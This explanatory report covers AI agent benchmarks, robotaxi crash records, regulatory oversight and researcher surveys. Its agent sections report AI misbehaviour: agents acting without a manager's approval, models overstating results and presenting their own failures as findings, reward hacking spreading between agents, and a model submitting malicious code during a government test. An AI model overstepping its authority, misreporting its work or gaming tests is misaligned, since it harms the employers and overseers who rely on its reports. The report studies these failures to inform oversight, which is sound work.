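An agent that is 99% accurate per step has only about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of finishing 100 independent steps without a mistake. Raising that chance to 90% would require about 99.9% accuracy per step, or a tenth as many errors.

The steps in a real task aren't independent, because one mistake can cause others. In the physics test reported in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on the model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest. Agents can also correct themselves. If a coding agent makes an error on one step in a hundred but runs its own tests and repairs nine out of ten errors before moving on, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting mistake, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%.

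An agent's success rate on whole tasks can't be worked out from its success rate on single steps without knowing how its errors cluster. An agent that made exactly one mistake in every 100-step task would get 99% of its steps right but never finish a task correctly. If it instead got every step wrong in one task out of 100 and made no mistakes in the others, it would still get 99% of its steps right, but it would complete 99% of its tasks. The 37% figure is a useful warning about long tasks, but measuring an agent's reliability requires testing it on whole tasks, more than once.

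### Three attempts at the same workday

In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing. Each agent starts the day with an inbox, a calendar and a folder of background material. Other AI models play its coworkers, who have their own roles and goals. The writing and scheduling are deliberately easy, but dealing with coworkers and customers is hard because the agent has to know whose approval it needs, what it may tell a customer and what it must keep to itself. It passes only if it meets all of the day's requirements.

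The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, passed 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 50% of them every time. On a single attempt, it succeeded about 68% of the time. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed 97% of the tasks at least once and 32% every time. The real figures are closer together because some tasks were reliably easy for the agent and others reliably hard. An employer could use repeated trials to learn which jobs to hand over. But on about a third of the tasks, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single demonstration could easily mislead a buyer.

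On one of those tasks, the agent acted as a television programming director dealing with a network broadcast that displaced a local show. It rebuilt the schedule and informed everyone who needed to know. But in two of its three attempts, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those two attempts, it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

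Barres and colleagues divided the requirements according to what made them difficult and had professionals try some of the same workdays:

| What made the requirement difficult | Average agent met | Three best agents met | Average agent's lead over the professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task itself | 92.8% | 96.1% | 26 points |
| Working with other people, apart from discretion | 76.3% | 89.2% | 21 points |
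| Keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 61.3% | 74.1% | 1 point, which could be chance |

The professionals struggled partly because the test was harder on them than on the agents. They were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. They had an AI assistant in about two thirds of the graded workdays. Their scores are a low estimate of what experienced employees could do, so the agents' lead doesn't show that the agents are better at these jobs.

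Giving a model more time to reason reduced failures to do something required by 30%, but reduced failures to avoid something forbidden by only 10%. Models that scored higher on a broad index of capability also did better on most requirements, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.30 for requirements to keep information confidential. The confidentiality result rests on 36 requirements, which reviewers disagreed about more than the others, but it supports testing discretion separately. A common failure was revealing a secret in the wording of a refusal to share it.

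The tasks were harder than a random sample of workdays because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed at least once. The 50% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents fail at ordinary office work. On the other hand, the AI model that graded the runs tended to be too lenient when it erred, and the simulated coworkers may be more patient than real ones. Each test also lasted a single day, so it couldn't show whether an agent would remember a promise a month later.

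### Real work at a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work rather than on simulated jobs. For the first round, published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly. These ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from a human colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the AI.

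*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to review itself would not have solved the problem.

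An AI can score 82% on a task and still be unable to do 82% of the job, because one serious error can make the whole piece of work unusable. A six-paragraph article with five sound paragraphs and a false central claim might earn five points out of six, but no editor would publish it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from the October round. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who read only the write-up.

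Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that step. An employee can see at a glance whether a chart is acceptable, so an agent that usually succeeds is already useful for this task. It takes much longer to discover that a confidently worded summary is based on a flawed experiment.

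The people who set the test's standard know the work well. But the test covers only a few kinds of task at one organization, whose staff both set the standard and did the grading. A law firm or a hospital might find different weaknesses.

### Where agents match the experts

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for unpublished problems with answers that were easy to check and hard to guess. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it. In one problem, the agent had to find a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to solve it. The researchers estimate that before modern agents, other experts would have needed several days.

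GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. No agent solved the problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that could have produced it. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when the physicists checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions.

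Each agent tried the set only once with web access, so the result is little evidence of consistency. A score of 49 out of 50 is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. Some physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the researchers couldn't rule out that answers had leaked. These limitations don't change the main finding that the best agents can do calculations few people in the world could do as quickly.

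These results can be reconciled with the office tests. In the physics test, people had already chosen a worthwhile problem and stated it precisely, and a wrong answer had no effect until somebody used it. Agents also met over 90% of the purely technical requirements in CoworkerBench, but they failed more often when they had to work out what someone wanted or whether a decision was theirs to make. Chandra and colleagues report that in their experience, which they couldn't quantify, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard.

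An agent may therefore be ready to do calculations for a physicist who can check them, but not to handle the physicist's correspondence, even though that is much easier work.

### Failures that nobody reports

An agent is much safer to rely on if people find out when it fails. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method for AI models. They aimed to match the improvement human researchers had achieved with a recent method, unknown to the agents, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. Both agents overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still fell short.

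A company might hope to catch such failures by having one AI check another. CoworkerBench tested this by asking five models to read records of simulated workdays and say whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. In 39% of the cases they let through, they described the act that broke the requirement and approved of it. One wrote that the television director was entitled to offer the advertiser the slot.

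An AI grader did far better when given a list of specific requirements, matching the agreed view of two human reviewers 97.8% of the time. So an AI supervisor may be useful once people have listed what an agent must not do, but it is a poor substitute for that list. An employer can write down the obvious rules for a job in an afternoon, but it takes longer to identify the unstated rules that everyone follows, which agents tend to break.

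### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly have agents work in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one agent in a group cheats by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to pass without doing the work. Vaid ran 17 experiments and recorded the design and predictions of each beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

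The agents received programming problems in which one of the automatic tests required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to tamper with the tests or hard-code answers for particular inputs, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and far more of them copied it when it was labeled "accepted". That experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the agents' own explanations, which might leave out the real reason for their behavior.

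In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Many companies could write such a sentence without expecting it to encourage cheating.

Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Warnings worked better, provided they came before the system accepted the cheat. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent reduced the number of cheaters from 54 out of 84 to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid recommends running hidden tests on any work, and passing on warnings, before the system accepts it.

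In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These figures are weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its neighbors to cheat even without copying. When the agents moved on to another problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

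The total of 20,111 agents overstates their variety. Vaid counted each session as an agent, counted it again in each round, and used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in the first 14 experiments. Later experiments found the same pattern in other OpenAI models and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5. When shown an accepted cheat, Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Vaid cites another team that found an earlier one copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

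The experiments show that a test of one agent can badly underestimate how often a group of agents will break a rule. The experiments can't show how often this happens in companies, because every problem contained an impossible test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A firm could estimate its risk by counting how many of its automatic tests are wrong and how often its agents pass those tests anyway.

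### How quickly the results go out of date

In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a trial that people still cite as evidence that AI slows programmers down. According to METR's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took about 20% longer.

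That was a well-designed trial of tools that are now far out of date. METR began another in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but concluded in February 2026 that the data were unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If, for example, half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and refuse to join, while the rest save nothing, the trial would show no benefit even though the average saving is 20%. METR thought AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

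The failed trial shows how a technology becomes harder to test as it spreads, because a fair comparison needs people who are still willing to work without it. Developers may have refused to work without AI because it helped them, but their refusal made it harder to measure how much. Researchers who want to know how agents affect nurses' or accountants' work would do well to start before most people in those jobs depend on agents.

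Other results have become outdated just as quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animation, and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. At its launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced twice. In November 2026, a reader commenting on Epoch's October article still quoted the 2.5% figure. On Epoch's own tasks, the highest average rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although small changes in the tasks could account for part of the increase.

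Testing is also becoming more difficult, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) notes in its full title. Physicists had to correct their own answers before they could grade GPT-6 Astra fairly, and few organizations can spare experts to do that for every new model.

Failures in tests of older agents may overstate the weaknesses of current ones, but an older agent's success doesn't guarantee that a newer one will succeed. A newer model may write better code and still be no better at protecting confidential information. A company may also give it more permissions because the last model did well. Before switching models, the company could rerun a fixed set of its own tasks several times each, including some where the agent should stop and ask.

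## How autonomous systems in use have performed and been overseen

An agent can pass every test and still fail at work, because customers, bad weather and other people's mistakes can create situations the testers didn't include. Records of real use can reveal those failures, but they are much more informative when they also show how much the system was used. Driverless taxis have the best records of this kind.

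### Robotaxis on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes how often they crashed, along with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages and totals imply roughly these counts, which include crashes that were somebody else's fault:

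| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, estimated | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The two sets of records are hard to compare directly because robotaxi companies must report even minor contact to the government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. According to a federal estimate, drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to include the missing crashes, which increases its estimated reduction in injury crashes from about 74% to 82%. It makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

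In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently reviewed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, then used the descriptions of the rest to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

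The cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The true difference is probably larger, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a person should have reported, but only the human crashes that people did report.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 35% there and 76% in Phoenix. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, but part of the gap may come from another of Waymo's adjustments. Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, and dense neighborhoods have more crashes.

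San Francisco accounted for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had, so the overall comparison depends heavily on that city. Even if Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate there were twice the true rate, its cars would still have had about three quarters fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers. The exact percentage is open to dispute, but the error would have to be much larger for the cars to be as dangerous as human drivers.

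The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving a 20-year-old car. Including them is reasonable for estimating how robotaxis change the safety of a city's traffic, but it makes the comparisons less useful to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional in a new car. Waymo says no public data would allow a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of crashes.

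Waymo's published comparison has other gaps. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, so the comparison covers fewer than half of the places where it now operates. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo had driven, which is too few to measure with any precision how robotaxis affect deaths.

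Even so, these figures are good enough for a rough estimate of how many injury crashes a delay in deployment would fail to prevent. Waymo's cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At the 6 million miles a week they were driving in November, there would be about 19 fewer injury crashes a week if every robotaxi mile replaced a mile with a human driver. But robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. If 40% of their miles replaced no human driving, the reduction would be about ten crashes a week, or 500 a year. It would be smaller still if some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

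People who think robotaxis arrived too soon have to weigh any harm a slower release would have prevented against the benefits it would have delayed. Waymo's release was already fairly slow. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and the public could not ride in its driverless taxis until 2020, in Phoenix. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

### Faults that crash rates miss

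On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The cars in the construction zone hit nothing and injured nobody, so their mistake does not appear in crash figures, even though it could easily have killed a road worker.

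California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from every freeway in the state six days after the first incident, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" and said that similar incidents happened on May 18. Waymo then also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

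Waymo already knew that construction zones were a problem. In May it stopped using freeways in four metropolitan areas while it improved its software for construction zones and flooded roads, the Miami Herald reported. It expected to resume freeway driving soon. The November incidents suggest that either it resumed before solving the problem or its tests of the new software missed some kinds of road closure.

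Waymo's millions of miles could not have settled whether its cars were safe on freeways, because the company compares them with people driving on surface streets. A good record on those streets is weak evidence about freeways, where traffic moves faster and a stopped car is more dangerous. Delaying the freeway service by another year would have lost little of the measured safety benefit. The complaint that Waymo moved too fast is therefore fairly persuasive for freeways, and much more so than for city streets.

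Waymo issued two recalls within days of the ban, Sinkewicz (2026) reported on November 21 in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned people directing traffic by hand. Some cars had not stayed stopped when police officers signaled them to. The recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Because Waymo's cars share software, they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas one human driver misreading a police officer doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so.

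A recall may not fix the problem that prompted it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over illegal passing of stopped school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency wanted to know whether a 2025 software recall had stopped the violations, Chen reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Because children rarely step out from behind a bus, a car could pass many buses illegally before it hit anyone, so regulators are right to count violations rather than wait for a crash.

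Some harms to passengers don't involve traffic. Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* between preventing crashes and protecting the people a ride affects, inside the car and on the curb. A passenger who becomes ill in a robotaxi, for example, has no driver to notice. Both now work for companies concerned with safety, so they have some stake in the subject, but a crash rate can't measure cases like the ill passenger's.

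### Taking a service off the road

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the clearest example of a regulator reversing a deployment. California suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver in October 2023, after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The order took effect immediately, and Cruise stopped its driverless service to review how its cars operated, according to The Truth About Cars' *California DMV Suspends Cruise Driverless Vehicle Permits*. The company could still test cars with a safety driver.

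In a statement quoted by The Blaze, the department said it could suspend or revoke permits immediately when there was an unreasonable risk to the public, and for as long as it saw fit. It didn't need a new law or a court victory first. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, which General Motors stopped funding at the end of 2024. A later paper from the California State Assembly still listed both permits as lost.

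California also requires companies to get permits in steps, first to test with a driver, then to test without one, and then to open a service to the public. According to the same paper, 36 companies had permission to test with a driver, but only six had permission to test without one. The state can demand more evidence before each step.

All this is good evidence that some autonomous AI can be recalled after its release. The recall was possible because one company owned all the cars and could order them off the road, the company needed a permit that a regulator could withdraw, and its passengers had other ways to get home. The first two conditions don't hold for an agent with open weights, and the third may not last even for robotaxis. If people in a city sold their cars because driverless taxis were so cheap, a regulator would hesitate much longer before suspending the service.

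### How much freedom people give software agents

For software agents, nobody publishes anything like Waymo's table. The best public data come from developers' own logs.

Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They lengthened steadily, without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that people were becoming more willing to let the agent work alone. The figure then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

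At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the idea that users supervise an agent less as it proves more reliable, but people may have been getting used to the tool. Anthropic's programmers also know its weaknesses better than most customers do.

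People supervised agents less closely on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every action becomes tedious when there are hundreds, and that the hardest tasks may come from experienced users who prefer to let the agent run. Both reasons make sense, but a hard task with many steps also gives the agent more chances to go wrong.

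Claude Code provides some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask the user questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops it asked the user to choose between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent that asks which approach to take could still fail to ask before deleting customer records, and in laboratory tests agents have often failed to recognize that a decision belonged to somebody else.

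Anthropic also had its model rate agents' actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Most scored low for risk, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. Looking up patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and publishing repairs to live websites averaged 3.6. Trading cryptocurrency for profit with little supervision averaged only 2.2, although such trading can lose people their savings. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests.

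In a later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

These studies are useful, and few other companies have published anything as detailed. But they measure how much freedom people give agents without measuring what the agents do with it. It is as if Waymo had published how often passengers pressed the stop button but not how often its cars crashed. A developer could come closer to measuring outcomes by asking a random sample of customers, a month after each task, whether they had found a serious mistake and what it took to fix.

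Companies publish even less about safety tests of their agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information about 30 prominent agents and wrote to the developers. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent as a whole.

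A company may run tests and keep the results private, so the index doesn't show that 25 agents went on sale untested. Some companies build on a model whose developer has published its own safety tests, but those tests reveal little about what happens once another company has connected the model to a customer's email and bank account. The index describes the market at the end of 2025, and some developers may have published more since. Still, an employer choosing between two agents at that time usually had no way to compare their safety.

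### A prescribing pilot that loosens in stages

Utah is trying a more cautious kind of release. On October 5, 2026, the state let an AI system from the company Nolla Health begin issuing new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes how supervision changes as the number of patients grows:

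| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterward |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the doctor begins as an approver and gradually becomes an observer. In the first stage, the doctor's approval protects patients and produces evidence, since the company can count how often the doctor would have prescribed something else. In the second, a patient may already be using the wrong cream by the time the doctor sees the decision. That would be reckless with many drugs, but the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The list excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects.

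Checking the first few hundred patients is more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If the system made no serious errors with its first 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, the plausible maximum falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would have only a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. Once the doctor checks only a sample, errors can go unnoticed for longer. If the weekly sample contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, the doctor would find an error in fewer than one week in five.

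This is probably good enough for acne cream, but it would not be for blood thinners. A rare mistake with those could kill someone, so the early stages would need to include thousands of patients. The number of patients alone is also a poor reason to relax supervision. A state that copied the scheme for riskier drugs should require a low error rate at each stage and move the system back a stage if the rate rose.

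Utah had already let another company's system renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewing a prescription a doctor once chose is easier than choosing a new one, so the state has been allowing more discretion while keeping the possible harm small. This is close to what Gans recommends when people can learn about a technology only by using it. The pilot is too recent to show whether the prescriptions are good, or whether a doctor who has approved 80 sensible ones still reads the 81st carefully.

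### Counting incidents and attacks

To tell whether a system is becoming more error-prone, the number of incidents has to be divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Suppose the online shop's agent sends three wrong refunds in September and six in October. If it handled 300 refunds in September and 1,200 in October, its error rate halved, from 1% to 0.5%, even though it made twice as many errors.

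The number of miles that autonomous cars have driven is often not publicly known. Between 2021 and 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's vehicles, including those with a safety driver, and 50 involving Cruise's. We can't tell from these counts which company's cars were more dangerous, because the law requires companies to report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but its competitors do not.

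Counts of crashes and mistakes can also mislead. Until 2025, a robotaxi scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot officially counted as a crash, though few people would call the police about that. A company that looks hard for its agent's mistakes will also report more of them than a careless competitor.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest to measure, because attackers don't publish figures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of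 October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026).

The Japanese figures average about 52 reports a day, at least seven times the rate in the spring. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance. But the reports cover breaches of every kind, many of which people think involved AI. They can't show how many breaches would have happened without AI, or what proportion of attacks succeeded. A single flaw in a popular product can also expose hundreds of organizations in the same week. To find out how much AI agents contributed to the rise, investigators would have to record for each breach how the attacker got in and what evidence there was of an AI agent.

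The British report supports both sides of the argument about Pandora's box. Attackers use open models, among other tools, and nobody can take those models back. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but it doesn't help a small clinic that has never had good security practice. Resold access is easier to stop because a company that runs its own model can close the accounts involved once it finds them.

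### Incidents during testing

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test caused a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards for the test. It said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

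Neither of these incidents began with a customer using a product, so they are better evidence about how developers and governments test powerful models than about whether companies put agents to use too soon. People often cite them as proof of the latter. A rule that kept agents off the market for another year would not have prevented either incident, and might have led to more testing of the same kind.

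They also weaken an assumption behind many arguments for waiting. In the simplest economic models, a year of laboratory testing reveals danger without causing any. That is a fair description of testing a drug on rabbits, but a test of a capable agent can affect outsiders who never agreed to take part if the agent can reach the internet. Testers can reduce the risk by cutting the test off from real networks, though this makes it less realistic. When they need real access, they should plan the test as they would a small deployment, with someone watching who can stop it.

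### Whether oversight kept up

California's regulators acted quickly on robotaxis, suspending Cruise within weeks of its worst accident and taking Waymo off the freeways within a week. They could do so because an error by a car on a public road is hard to hide, and because the companies needed their permission to operate. Even here, the government depends on information that companies choose to share. Teoh and colleagues warn that their method, which involves reading every crash report, is unsustainable as fleets grow. Requiring companies to report their miles by city and type of road would cost little and let researchers compare all the companies.

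Oversight of the most capable models is much weaker. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models (aims or conduct that their developers never intended) was low as of July. METR's best guess in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. METR gave less credit to the company's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave.

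That reason will weaken as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves credit for letting outsiders see enough to criticize it. But METR is a private organization and cannot withdraw a model the way California can withdraw a permit. It can only publish its opinion and hope that the company or a government acts on it. In 2026, oversight of models like these consisted largely of companies assessing themselves, with a few outsiders checking some of the work.

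The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, to manage the risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the systems. The first of these requirements were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27, less than a week before that deadline, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

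There was a practical case for the delay. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and rules that nobody knows how to follow are more likely to produce paperwork than safety. But the EU postponed only the duties and let companies go on selling the systems. Lawmakers could have kept the riskiest uses off the market until the standards were ready, or applied the simplest duties, such as keeping records, on the original date. Records from those 16 months would have helped regulators learn which systems were failing and how often. Instead, a company could sell software for screening job applicants in Europe in the autumn of 2026 without meeting any of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

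## Surveys of AI researchers, other experts and the public

Tests and accident records can show how much harm an autonomous system does, but surveys are a better guide to how much harm people will accept in return for its benefits. Most Americans now think AI is advancing too quickly, while AI researchers were divided when pollsters last asked large numbers of them. Very few surveys of either group have covered the agents and robotaxis already in use.

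### Researchers on the pace of progress

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts, a group that also studies technologies people have declined to pursue. All the researchers had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Among other things, the survey asked them "what rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally".

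Somewhat slower progress was the most popular answer (29.9%), followed by the current speed (26.9%), somewhat faster (22.8%), much faster (15.6%) and much slower (4.8%). In total, about 35% preferred slower progress and 38% faster. Most questions went to only some of the researchers. If about 1,300 people answered this one, as with several others, the lead of less than four points for faster progress could be due to chance.

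The instruction to assume that all projects change speed together matters because a researcher who fears that a rival country will get ahead might oppose slowing down alone but welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone. AI Impacts removed that reason for opposing a slowdown, and most researchers still didn't choose one. However, 70% in the same survey thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, twice the share that wanted slower progress.

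University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked whether they agreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible". About 40% disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The 40% may include researchers who were happy with the current speed or wanted it to be a little faster, so it can't be read as the share who wanted AI to slow down. For the same reason, the result doesn't necessarily show that these researchers were more cautious than those in the AI Impacts survey.

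Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable were more likely to favor developing AI as quickly as possible. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most tasks, though UCL didn't define the term. Perhaps these researchers saw little point in delaying something that would happen anyway, or perhaps people enthusiastic about AI tend to hold both opinions. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

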